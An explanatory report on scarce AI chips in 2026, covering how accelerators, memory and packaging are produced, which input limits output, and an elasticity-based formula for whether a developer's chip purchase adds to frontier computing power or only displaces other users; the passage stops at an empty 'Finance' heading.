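# Scarce AI chips: does buying them add to frontier computing power or only move it?

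## What AI chips are made of, and what counts as frontier compute

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors for training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. "Compute" means the computing power they supply. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, need compute for research, training and answering users' requests. In 2026 they have wanted more of it than chipmakers could deliver. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes chip production as the main limit on how fast the industry can expand.

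Suppose a developer buys 100,000 more AI chips in a year when no factory has capacity left to sell. The developer can now train a larger model or serve more users, but the world as a whole may not train more frontier AI. The order may have led a factory to make chips it would not otherwise have made. Or the chips may have come out of another customer's allocation. That customer may be a rival developer, which now trains less, or a company that would have used the chips to rank advertisements. To tell these outcomes apart, we need to know how chips are made and which kind of computing power we are counting.

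### From design to data centre

Production begins with a design. Nvidia and AMD design AI chips for sale. Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, while Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops Trainium with partners such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI hardware. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that designing a leading chip takes a year or longer. Designers draw the circuit for one manufacturing process, using data from the factory, so they cannot easily move a finished design to another factory.

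The factory nearly always belongs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC builds the circuits on a logic wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across. It lays down material, exposes it to ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, etches part of it away, and repeats this over hundreds of steps. One wafer yields dozens of usable dies, the rectangles of silicon that do the computing. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which is used for several of the newest AI chips, costs about $20,000.

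A fast die would be underused if data reached it slowly, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked layers of ordinary memory silicon with copper channels running vertically through them. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make it. CNAS notes that a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many memory wafers as a gigabyte of the standard memory in phones and laptops, so a manufacturer that expands HBM production gives up a lot of standard memory output.

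TSMC then joins the dies and memory stacks on a shared base, using a form of advanced packaging called Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS) that nearly every major AI chip goes through. Testing and cutting the logic wafer takes one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and further tests take about eight more. In its component data, Epoch AI places the completion of the logic wafer about ten weeks before the finished chip ships. In a separate analysis, it places die fabrication about sixteen weeks before.

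A packaged chip cannot work on its own, so manufacturers mount it in a server with ordinary processors and networking equipment. A data centre operator must then house the server somewhere with enough cooling and electricity. A data centre typically draws about twice the power rating of the AI chips inside it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Operators include cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave) and technology companies that build data centres for their own use, such as Meta.

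Installation adds further delay. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), CoreWeave reported about three months between delivery and first revenue in May 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a chip starts working between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia sells it. Based on these figures, a logic die that comes off TSMC's existing production line today would start work in about four to ten months. Building a new factory takes two to four years, sometimes longer, largely because its clean rooms, where a speck of dust can ruin a chip, are slow to build.

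### Binding constraints and supply elasticity

Every AI chip needs a logic die, HBM and packaging, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Suppose that in some quarter TSMC has wafers for 1.2 million AI chips and packaging for 1.1 million, while the memory makers can supply HBM for 1 million. The industry can make only 1 million chips, and extra wafers or packaging add nothing until more HBM arrives. HBM is then the binding constraint, the scarcest input, which alone sets output at that time. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, applies this reasoning to all three inputs. The constraint can also lie outside the chip: CNAS reports that electricity for data centres was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025.

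Supply elasticity is the percentage rise in output that follows a 1% rise in price. If buyers bid the price up by 10% and makers produce 1% more chips, the elasticity is 0.1. If the elasticity is zero, a higher bid changes who gets the chips and what they pay, but not how many are made.

An elasticity means little unless the period is specified. Over a few months, a factory can do little more than postpone maintenance and run its machines harder, as TSMC has done. Over several years, a chipmaker can build new factories, but whether it does depends partly on its willingness to take the risk. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing policy, says in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory without customers and ran it below 80% of capacity.

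The elasticity of supply depends on the product as well as the time period. Even if TSMC cannot make more wafers this year, it may still be able to make more AI chips by giving AI chip designers wafers that would have gone to phone makers. The supply of AI chips can therefore be more elastic than the supply of wafers.

### Counting chips: stock and flow

The number of chips is a misleading measure of computing power because a new model may do several times the work of an old one. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which counts one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, as 1. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calculates H100e by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so 100,000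 TPUv7s equal about 230,000 H100e.

H100e is a fair measure of how much hardware exists but a rougher one of what the hardware can do, because it is based on specifications, and performance in real work can differ widely from them. When a model answers users, for example, speed depends heavily on how quickly data move through the memory, which H100e leaves out. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

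The stock of AI chips is everything installed so far, and the flow is what factories add in a quarter or a year. Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100e in total by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of that was in operation if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. These totals ignore the retirement of old chips, which makes little difference while sales grow this fast. The stock tripled during 2025, so about two thirds of all the AI computing power ever sold was less than a year old.

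The total stock of AI computing power and the flow of new computing power sold each quarter grow at different rates, and writers sometimes quote one rate for the other. The stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The flow has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023, according to Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the flow keeps growing at that rate, the stock's growth will gradually fall towards 2.5-fold a year.

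Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 of its H200 chips in inventory at the end of 2025. Selling chips from inventory takes up no factory capacity, because TSMC has already made them, but IFP points out that a sale can still leave another willing buyer without chips.

### Buying and renting

A developer can "secure" chips without buying any. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and instead rent capacity from cloud companies. Meta buys large quantities of Nvidia chips for its own data centres and increasingly leases capacity as well, according to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

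Buying new chips places an order with the production chain. Renting may do so indirectly, if the cloud company orders more chips to fulfil the contract, or it may only reassign machines that are already running. It is hard for outsiders to tell when the chips were ordered, because the large cloud companies order from Nvidia years ahead. When a developer announces a rental contract, the cloud company may have ordered the chips long before, without a particular customer in mind.

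### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

**Silicon output of all kinds** covers every chip that factories make, including those for phones, laptops and cars. AI chips are a modest part of it, even at the advanced end. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Chip output and AI computing power can also grow at different speeds. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates imply that the world's output of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers rose by roughly half, from about 2.5 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025, while the AI computing power installed in a year grew 2.7-fold.

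**Total AI compute** is the capacity of all AI chips in operation, whoever uses them. Much of it is unrelated to the best-known chatbots and is used to select posts and advertisements on social networks, generate images, run smaller companies' models, and support work in biology and robotics.

**Frontier compute** is the part that the developers of the most capable models use for research, training and serving. It was probably less than half of the total at the end of 2025, but its boundary is imprecise. Epoch AI's figures cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. For now, they leave out the leading Chinese developers, which have fewer chips but compete on the quality of their models. Google and Meta divide their chips between their frontier laboratories and their advertising businesses, and outsiders can only estimate the split. Cloud companies also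 run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI judges that how this capacity is counted can change a developer's total by 10 to 25%.

**The compute in one training run** is a count of operations, while the other measures of compute describe capacity. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* defines it as all the operations used to train a model, including fine-tuning. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported that the highest estimate so far was about 940 septillion operations (9.4 × 10²⁶), for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. 100,000 H100e would take about 55 days to perform that many operations at the H100's paper rate of 1,979 trillion a second. A real run would take longer because chips fall short of their paper rate.

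OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, so even a record training run need not occupy most of a developer's chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D). In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Any of these quantities can rise while another stays fixed. The table starts with an invented world that makes 4 million advanced wafers a year and runs 10 million H100e, of which frontier developers use 4 million. The largest training run uses 200,000 H100e for three months. Each later row changes one thing from that starting point.

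| Event | Advanced wafers per year | Total AI compute (H100e) | Frontier compute (H100e) | Largest training run (H100e for three months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 million | 10 million | 4 million | 200,000 |
| TSMC turns wafers for phones into 100,000 H100e of AI chips, and an advertising company buys them | 4 million | 10.1 million | 4 million | 200,000 |
| A frontier developer rents 100,000 H100e that an advertising company used before, and serves its customers with them | 4 million | 10 million | 4.1 million | 200,000 |
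| The developer with the largest run rents 100,000 H100e from another frontier developer and adds them to the run | 4 million | 10 million | 4 million | 300,000 |

IFP cites reports that Nvidia would cut production of some gaming GPUs by as much as 30 to 40% in 2026 to free memory for AI chips, which yields more AI compute from the same memory factories. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, its competitor xAI's data centre in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100e. The lease raised Anthropic's compute by that amount but did not itself add to the frontier total.

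## How to calculate what one purchase adds

Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 is easy to account for, because the chips already existed and passed from one frontier developer to another. An order for new chips is harder to account for. The buyer's gain is clear, but the effect on everyone else depends on what would have happened without the order.

The calculation therefore compares two worlds that start out the same, except that a buyer acquires Q chips in only one of them. Factories make some of these chips only because of the order, so no other user loses out on them. The fraction of the order made up of such chips is the additional share, *a*. The remaining Q(1 − *a*) are displaced chips, which other users go without. A chip from a warehouse can also count as additional if nobody else would have bought it.

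Comparing this year's supply with last year's would overstate what one purchase adds. The stock of AI compute roughly triples every year, and most of that growth would have happened without any one purchase.

### How much of an order leads to extra production

Suppose makers sell 10 million AI chips a year, and a new buyer wants 100,000 more, or 1% of the market, at whatever price it takes. The buyer bids up the price, so makers produce more and other buyers buy less. The price stops rising when the extra production and the chips that other buyers give up add up to 100,000.

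The split depends on the supply elasticity, εs, and on its counterpart for buyers, the demand elasticity, εd: the percentage change in the quantity they want after a 1% rise in price. The demand elasticity is negative, because buyers want less at a higher price, so the formula uses its size, |εd|. If the price rises by x%, makers produce εs·x% more and other buyers take |εd|·x% less. Together these must free 1% of the market for the new buyer, so x = 1/(εs + |εd|). The makers' part of the order is εs·x, which gives

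*a* = εs / (εs + |εd|)

An order for 2% of the market would double the price rise but leave *a* the same. The table shows the calculation for an order of 100,000 chips with |εd| = 1.

| Supply elasticity | Price rise | Extra chips made | Chips other buyers give up | Additional share (*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.91% | about 9,000 | about 91,000 | about 0.09 |
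| 2 | 0.33% | about 67,000 | about 33,000 | about 0.67 |

This is a standard result. The textbook chapter *3.2 Supply and Demand Changes* derives it for supply and demand curves with constant elasticities, then shows that it holds approximately for other curves when the change in demand is small. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Cumulative elasticity factor derivation* derives the same ratio for how far output falls when some buyers stop buying, so the formula also applies when a developer cancels an order. With εs = 0.1 and |εd| = 1, cancelling 100,000 chips cuts production by about 9,000, and other buyers purchase the other 91,000.

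The value of *a* depends on how the two elasticities compare, so a low supply elasticity does not by itself make *a* small. If εs and |εd| are both 0.1, makers supply half the order, although the price has to rise by 5% for them to do so.

In a real example from farming, Roberts and Schlenker (2010) studied a US rule that requires fuel companies to blend ethanol into petrol (*Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*). The rule uses about 5% of the calories in the world's maize, wheat, rice and soybeans. Farmers hardly respond to price, with a supply elasticity of about 0.1, but food consumers and livestock owners respond even less. They predicted that food prices would rise by about 30%, farm output would rise by about 3.5%, and other uses of the crops would fall by about 1.5%. Extra farming would therefore supply about 70% of what the ethanol makers took. *a*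 is certain to be zero only when supply cannot respond at all.

### What is known about the elasticities

Estimates of both elasticities exist for ordinary computer memory (DRAM), but they are old. In 1999 the US International Trade Commission investigated whether Taiwanese companies were selling DRAM in the United States at unfairly low prices. In its report, *Dynamic Random Access Memory*, staff estimated the supply elasticity of US producers at 0.3 to 0.5 and the size of the demand elasticity at 0.3 to 0.7, which implies an *a* of between 0.3 and about 0.6. The staff reasoned that supply was inelastic because US factories were running at about 94% of capacity, and that demand was inelastic because memory had no close substitute and made up only 5 to 10% of the cost of a personal computer.

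These figures are informed judgements, not statistical estimates. The staff first suggested a supply elasticity of 0.5 to 1.0, then lowered it after Micron, which had brought the complaint, argued that it was too high. The figures are probably still too high for AI chips in 2026, when memory makers have sold out their HBM capacity for the year.

To calculate how many chips a purchase adds to the world, we need the elasticity of world production, not of supply to one country. In the same investigation, USITC staff suggested a much higher supply elasticity, 3 to 5, for memory from countries other than Taiwan and the United States, partly because producers such as Samsung could divert shipments from their other markets. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, those figures would put *a* near 0.9, even though most of the extra American supply might come from customers elsewhere.

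The calculation must also use the elasticity of AI chips, not of wafers. When AI companies outbid phone makers for production slots, as CNAS describes, the resulting AI chips count as additional because the loss falls on phone buyers, not on other users of AI chips.

The evidence on how demand for AI computing responds to price is thin and mixed. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, yet customers who held GPUs on demand would not give them up. This suggests that demand is inelastic. *Elastic Expectations*, by the trading firm Citadel Securities, suggests that demand is elastic. It found that the price of tokens, the units of text for which AI providers charge, had fallen by 40% since the end of June 2026, while AI spending per employee at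 the heaviest-spending 1% of companies rose by about half in July alone.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of price, because demand for AI was growing throughout. Roberts and Schlenker faced the same problem with crops. Without correcting for it, they estimated the supply and demand elasticities at about 0.02 each, several times too low. They solved it by using harvest shocks, mostly due to weather, which change supply for reasons unrelated to demand. A study of AI chips would need a similar shock, such as an earthquake that halts a factory. Without one, |εd| = 1 is only a convenient assumption. With a supply elasticity of 0.1, a demand elasticity of 0.3 would give an *a* of 0.25, while a demand elasticity of 3 would give 0.03.

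### From extra chips to frontier compute

The next step uses an accounting method created for this report, not an established result in economics. It tracks where each chip goes and, for now, assumes that all chips are equally powerful.

The buyer puts a fraction *b* of its new chips to frontier work, which adds *b*Q to frontier compute. Other users lose Q(1 − *a*) chips. Frontier developers would have used a fraction *f* of those, so frontier compute loses *f*Q(1 − *a*). The change in frontier compute, ΔF, is the gain minus the loss:

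ΔF = Q[*b* − *f*(1 − *a*)]

If a frontier developer orders 100,000 chips and uses them all for frontier work, *b* is 1. With *a* = 0.1, factories make 10,000 extra chips, and other users get 90,000 fewer. If 40% of those 90,000 chips would have gone to other frontier developers, those developers get 36,000 fewer, and the frontier gains 64,000. If 90% would have gone to them, they get 81,000 fewer, and the frontier gains only 19,000.

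If an advertising company that does no frontier work places the same order, *b* is 0. With *f* at 0.4, frontier compute then falls by 36,000 chips. The table compares these three results with three limiting cases.

| Case | *a* | *f* | *b* | Change in total AI compute | Change in frontier compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier buyer, displaces mostly other users | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | +10,000 | +64,000 |
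| Frontier buyer, displaces mostly frontier rivals | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | +10,000 | +19,000 |
| Buyer does no frontier work | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | +10,000 | −36,000 |
| Strict zero-sum view | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict additive view | 1 | any | 1 | +100,000 | +100,000 |
| Fixed total, growing frontier | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | +60,000 |

Frontier compute grows whenever *b* is larger than *f*(1 − *a*). When supply is nearly fixed, it grows if the buyer uses more of the chips for frontier work than the displaced users would have. An error in *f* then matters far more than an error in *a*. In the example, raising *f* from 0.4 to 0.9 reduces the gain in frontier compute by 45,000 chips. Raising *a* from 0 to 0.1 increases it by only 4,000 chips if *f* is 0.4, and 9,000 if *f* is 0.9.

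### The zero-sum and additive views

On the strict zero-sum view, factories make no extra chips (*a* = 0), and every displaced chip comes from another frontier developer (*f* = 1). A frontier developer's purchase then moves chips between developers without changing the frontier total. On the strict additive view, every chip in the order is extra production (*a* = 1). No other buyer loses chips, so *f* does not matter, and the frontier total grows by the number of chips the buyer uses for frontier work.

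The last row of the table lies between the two. The world has no more AI chips than before, but frontier compute grows by 60,000 because the buyer took most of its chips from companies that would have used them for something else. Frontier compute can therefore grow even when the supply of chips is fixed.

Writers who call the chip market zero-sum often mean that it is zero-sum between countries. CNAS calls the current allocation of chips zero-sum because every chip exported to an authoritarian country is one that American and allied companies go without. The formula fits this claim if F is the compute of American and allied companies. A Chinese buyer then has *b* = 0. With *a* = 0 and *f* = 1, an export of 100,000 chips leaves those companies with 100,000 fewer. But if F is frontier compute worldwide, and the Chinese buyer is itself a frontier developer, the same export does not change F.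 Whether an export is zero-sum can therefore depend on whose compute is counted.

According to IFP's study of H200 exports, the additive view would hold if TSMC and the memory makers had spare capacity, because Nvidia could then make more H200s for China without affecting the supply of other chips. IFP argues that they have almost none in 2026, which would put *a* close to zero. CNAS agrees about 2026 but expects the market to raise supply over several years, which would raise *a*. The two views are compatible if they describe different periods.

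### When price does not decide who gets chips

The derivation of *a* assumes that the price rises until the buyers who value chips least drop out. Much of the chip market in 2026 works differently. Chipmakers commit capacity through long contracts, and CNAS reports that extra capacity is then unavailable at any price. TSMC reserves some capacity for customers who have ordered steadily for years, such as Apple, even if they pay less. It reportedly turned down Nvidia and Broadcom when they asked for more. According to IFP, some customers have offered double the regular price to secure supply.

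Under this kind of rationing, the elasticities no longer determine *a*. If TSMC has filled every production slot and will not add more, *a* is zero for the whole order unless TSMC takes slots from products other than AI chips. If TSMC would otherwise have left a slot empty, the chips it makes in that slot are additional. To find *a*, we have to know what the factory would have made without the order.

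Rationing also changes who goes without chips. When chips go to the highest bidder, an advertising company that barely profits from them gives them up before a frontier developer does. In a queue, the loss falls on whoever is next in line, so a frontier developer willing to pay three times the price may lose its place to a company with an older contract. Frontier developers' willingness to pay the most therefore doesn't show that *f* is low.

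We can also look at contracts to see whose chips a purchase displaces. Nvidia has booked more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026, according to IFP. If Nvidia fills a new order from that allocation, its other customers get fewer chips. If it persuades TSMC to give it more capacity, Google or Amazon, which design their own chips, may get less instead. Apple may also get less, in which case the extra AI chips replace phone chips and add to total AI computing power.

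Long queues can also make displacement look larger than it is. CNAS says that during the chip shortage that followed the pandemic, customers placed duplicate orders to secure enough chips. Manufacturers expanded to meet this apparent demand and ended up with excess capacity. A new order takes no chips from other buyers if it only delays a duplicate that the customer would later have cancelled.

The rental market has a visible price, but frontier developers don't always pay it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in a 2026 blog post that developers need large, secure blocks of computing power, which they cannot assemble from short-term rentals. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, about twice the short-term price for the same hardware. A buyer that rents a few GPUs by the hour may therefore compete very little with a frontier developer, even if both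 rent the same GPU model.

### Delays, unequal chips and very large orders

A displaced customer usually still gets its chips, but later. Suppose factories ship a million AI chips a month, all of them already promised, and a new order for 100,000 goes to the front of the queue. Every later delivery slips by about three days. Each customer loses little, but at any moment the other customers together have 100,000 fewer chips than they would have had. The gap closes only when production catches up with demand. If that takes eighteen months, they lose the equivalent of 150,000 chips for a year. ΔF is the difference in frontier compute while the shortage lasts. It matters less as the stock grows, since 100,000 H100e were 0.5% of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 and will be a much smaller share a few years later.

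The assumption that chips are equally powerful is most clearly wrong when a factory makes an older model instead of a newer one. Nvidia's H200 uses six stacks of HBM, and its newer B200 uses eight of the same kind. IFP calculates that if the supply of this memory is fixed, making 100,000 H200s delays about 75,000 B200s. Because each B200 is much faster, the world gives up 1.7 times as much computing power as the H200s provide.

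We can allow for this by multiplying the displaced chips by a factor *r*, the computing power forgone for each unit acquired:

ΔF = Q[*b* − *r* *f*(1 − *a*)]

With *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *r* = 1.7, an order of 100,000 H200s adds the equivalent of 32,000 H200s to frontier compute if *f* is 0.4. If *f* is 0.9, the order removes the equivalent of 53,000, even though the buyer is a frontier developer. Total AI compute falls by the equivalent of 70,000 H200s in both cases. The net effect on frontier compute is zero when *f* is about 0.59. The ratio would differ if logic wafers or packaging were the binding constraint, because the two chip models use those inputs in different proportions.

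The formula for *a* also assumes that an order is small compared with the market. IFP cites reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026. An H200 has about the same 8-bit computing power as an H100, so those orders equaled roughly 15% of all the AI computing power sold in 2025. If the elasticities stay constant, the formula is only slightly inaccurate for an order of that size. With εs = 0.1 and |εd| = 1, it gives an additional share of 0.091, while the exact textbook expression gives about 0.085.

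But the elasticities are unlikely to stay constant. If factories have 3% of their capacity to spare, they can fill an order for 1% of the market without displacing other buyers. If the order is for 15%, they can fill only a fifth of it from spare capacity. A very large order can also increase supply, though, if the buyer commits for long enough to persuade a manufacturer to build a factory.

### How the answer changes with time

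The same buyer can have a different *a* for chips due next month and for chips due in four years. In 1999, USITC staff judged that American memory makers could barely increase shipments in the short run if prices rose, but could increase them by a relatively large amount within one to two years. Several companies had recently closed American factories, and owners could re-equip and reopen some of them within several quarters. Today's makers have no such idle factories, so TSMC has to build new ones.

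Demand also becomes more elastic over time. Mankiw (2015), an economics textbook, gives the example of petrol. Drivers cut back only slightly in the first months after a price rise, but later they buy more efficient cars and move closer to work. Users of AI chips can likewise write more efficient software or keep old machines running longer. This slows the rise in *a*. If the supply elasticity grows from 0.1 to 2 while |εd| stays at 1, *a* rises from 0.09 to 0.67. If |εd| also grows to 2, *a* reaches only 0.5. In that second case, with *f* at 0.9, the frontier compute added by a frontier developer's purchase of 100,000 chips would rise from about 18,000 chips to 55,000.

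A bet that the biologist Paul Ehrlich lost to the economist Julian Simon gives some reason to expect supply to respond to demand. Ehrlich had bet that a basket of metals would become more expensive in the decade to 1990. Patel doubts that this is a good guide to AI chips, because he considers their supply much less elastic than that of metals. He divides the roughly threefold yearly growth in AI computing capacity into three factors that multiply together: 1.4 from better chip technology, 1.2 from new factories and 1.8 from wafers that used to go into other devices.

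These growth rates are not elasticities, but they suggest where an additional AI chip would come from today. Most likely, an AI company would outbid a phone maker for the wafer. Patel expects that source to start running out by the end of 2027, when AI chips will take up 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre production. He also expects a shortage of the machines that print circuits to hold back new factories until at least 2030. If he is right about both, *a* could fall for a few years before it rises.

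## Finding which input limits chip production

An AI company that outbids a phone maker for logic wafers gets more AI chips only if there is also enough memory and packaging. The additional share, *a*, therefore depends on how much more of the scarcest input suppliers can produce. The scarcest input has changed since 2023, and in late 2026 chipmakers report shortages of nearly every input at once.

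### More wafers without more chips

To find the limit, we divide the supply of each input by the amount that one chip needs. The smallest result is the number of chips the industry can make:

Chips = min(D/d, H/h, P/p)

D, H and P are the supplies of logic dies, HBM stacks and packaging slots, and d, h and p are the amounts of each that go into one chip.

Suppose a chip needs two dies, eight HBM stacks and one packaging slot. In one quarter, TSMC makes 50,000 logic wafers with 60 usable dies on each, enough for 1.5 million chips. The memory makers deliver 9.6 million stacks, enough for 1.2 million chips, and TSMC can package 1.3 million. Memory therefore limits production to 1.2 million chips, and 600,000 dies are left over.

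A buyer now pays for 5,000 more wafers. At about $20,000 each, they cost $100 million and yield 300,000 more dies. The industry still makes 1.2 million chips, because the HBM has run out.

| Change from the starting point | Dies suffice for | HBM suffices for | Packaging suffices for | Chips made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 million | 1.2 million | 1.3 million | 1.2 million |
| 10% more logic wafers | 1.65 million | 1.2 million | 1.3 million | 1.2 million |
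| 10% more HBM | 1.5 million | 1.32 million | 1.3 million | 1.3 million |
| 10% more HBM and packaging | 1.5 million | 1.32 million | 1.43 million | 1.32 million |
| Designers switch to a chip with six stacks | 1.5 million | 1.6 million | 1.3 million | 1.3 million |

With 10% more HBM, the industry makes only 8% more chips, because packaging becomes the limit. Designers can also work around a shortage by changing the product, as in the last row, though a chip with less memory performs worse on some tasks.

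Chip designers try not to buy dies they cannot use, so they order the inputs in matching proportions. All three inputs can therefore be fully booked even when only one limits output. To identify the limiting input, we would need to know which one would yield more chips if its supply alone rose slightly. Suppliers mostly publish bookings and factory use, which are only indirect evidence of this.

### Logic wafers

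In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that demand was about three times what the company could produce. CNAS applies this figure to TSMC's advanced processes in general, while IFP applies it to the 3-nanometre process. Some analysts have assumed a much smaller gap. In July 2026, a Deutsche Bank analyst suggested that demand for 3-nanometre and newer wafers was 30 to 50% above supply, and asked Wei whether the true figure was higher (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Wei would not give a number but called the gap very big.

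These ratios describe the length of the queue, but factory use is better evidence of whether a new order can raise output. According to CNAS, TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at around 70% of capacity in early 2025 and have run near or above 100% since late that year. TSMC could have filled an extra order with idle machines when it was at 70%, but at full capacity it has to turn another customer away or convert machines from a different process.

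TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre production. This is practical because the two processes share 85 to 90% of their tools, according to IFP. But Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, use a process from the 5-nanometre family. Some conversions therefore replace one AI chip with another, and the supply of 3-nanometre wafers can grow faster than the supply of AI chips.

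In April, TSMC's Wei said that supply would not meet demand until 2027. But by October, the company expected 2027 to be even tighter than 2026, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. That month, Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large and he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded, according to the Chinese business journalist 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

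On 4 December, TSMC's C.C. Wei told customers at a ceremony in Arizona that he had no spare wafers for them. He blamed equipment suppliers for delivering too few chipmaking machines, according to the Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網's *沒多餘晶圓了！魏哲家點名3大設備商高層「台積電晶圓不夠去找他們要」* (2026).

### HBM and ordinary memory

All three HBM makers had sold out their 2026 capacity by early that year. In December 2025, Micron said it could meet only half to two thirds of its customers' demand for memory, IFP reports. That figure covers all types of memory, so the shortfall in HBM alone may be larger or smaller.

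Memory makers can produce more HBM by giving up several times as much standard memory. But AI already accounts for most demand for the underlying memory silicon, according to CNAS, so makers have less standard memory left to convert. They also need equipment to stack the memory, and Sean (2026) reports in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* that the amount of this equipment is growing far more slowly than prices.

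A large expansion by one supplier can add much less to total supply. Samsung planned to increase its HBM capacity by nearly 50% during 2026, but it had only about a fifth of the market, so IFP calculates that this would raise total capacity by about 10%. Most of the increase is for the newer HBM4, so it adds little supply for chips designed around HBM3e.

Sean reports that TrendForce, a market research company, expects the average price of HBM to rise from $1.67 per gigabit (an eighth of a gigabyte) in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027. If buyers pay twice as much and get little more memory, supply is inelastic. But part of the increase comes from a shift to the more expensive HBM4, which TrendForce expects to make up 51% of shipments in 2027.

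We can't tell from HBM's faster-rising price whether it is scarcer than logic wafers, because TSMC deliberately holds its prices down and makes customers queue instead. On its July call, TSMC said that its customers could not survive a sudden four- or fivefold increase, and Wei joked that he envied a memory company's 86% gross margin. TSMC's own was 67.7%.

It is also unclear how long the shortage will last. SK Hynix's chief executive has said it could continue until 2030, while Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns that the industry may later have too much capacity. Memory makers have gone from shortage to excess capacity before.

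### Advanced packaging

Packaging limited AI chip production in 2023. TSMC has since expanded its CoWoS packaging capacity considerably, and in May 2026 CNAS cited a SemiAnalysis assessment that this capacity was tight but easing. Even so, analysts had reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of a CoWoS shortage.

By July, packaging looked like a serious limit again. TSMC said its packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth. Asked about a rival packaging technology from Intel, Wei welcomed it because customers who could package chips elsewhere would buy more of TSMC's wafers. If more packaging alone would increase wafer sales, packaging rather than wafers was limiting at least some customers. That same month, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply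 chain* that packaging and wafers were both still tight.

Shortages of smaller parts can also delay a finished system. TSMC reported shortages of testing machines and of the power-management chips that data centres use. In December, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) reported that Broadcom had also identified optical components and circuit boards as limits. In principle, each of these belongs in the min formula, though makers may be able to expand production of some of them faster than chipmakers can expand a wafer factory.

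### Power and buildings

Since a data centre draws about twice the rating of its AI chips, a million new chips rated at 1 kilowatt each need about 2 gigawatts. To test whether power is the limit, we could compare the power available to new data centres in a given quarter with the power needed for the chips arriving that quarter. We would use the chips' arrival date because their wafers entered the factory months earlier.

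The public evidence is less direct. In January 2026, Wei said the bottleneck was TSMC's wafers rather than power, and that customers had asked him to solve the wafer problem first. In October, TSMC's assessment of American power supply and data centre construction was positive so far, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*. 박 reports that TSMC had sent teams to inspect conditions in the United States.

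TSMC has a good reason to check, because if its customers cannot plug in their chips, they will stop ordering and TSMC will be left with factories it doesn't need. It also has a reason to reassure investors, and its overall judgement does not rule out local shortages. In June, Wei listed power and cooling among the AI industry's needs and said that supply restrictions were "everywhere" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

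### Finance

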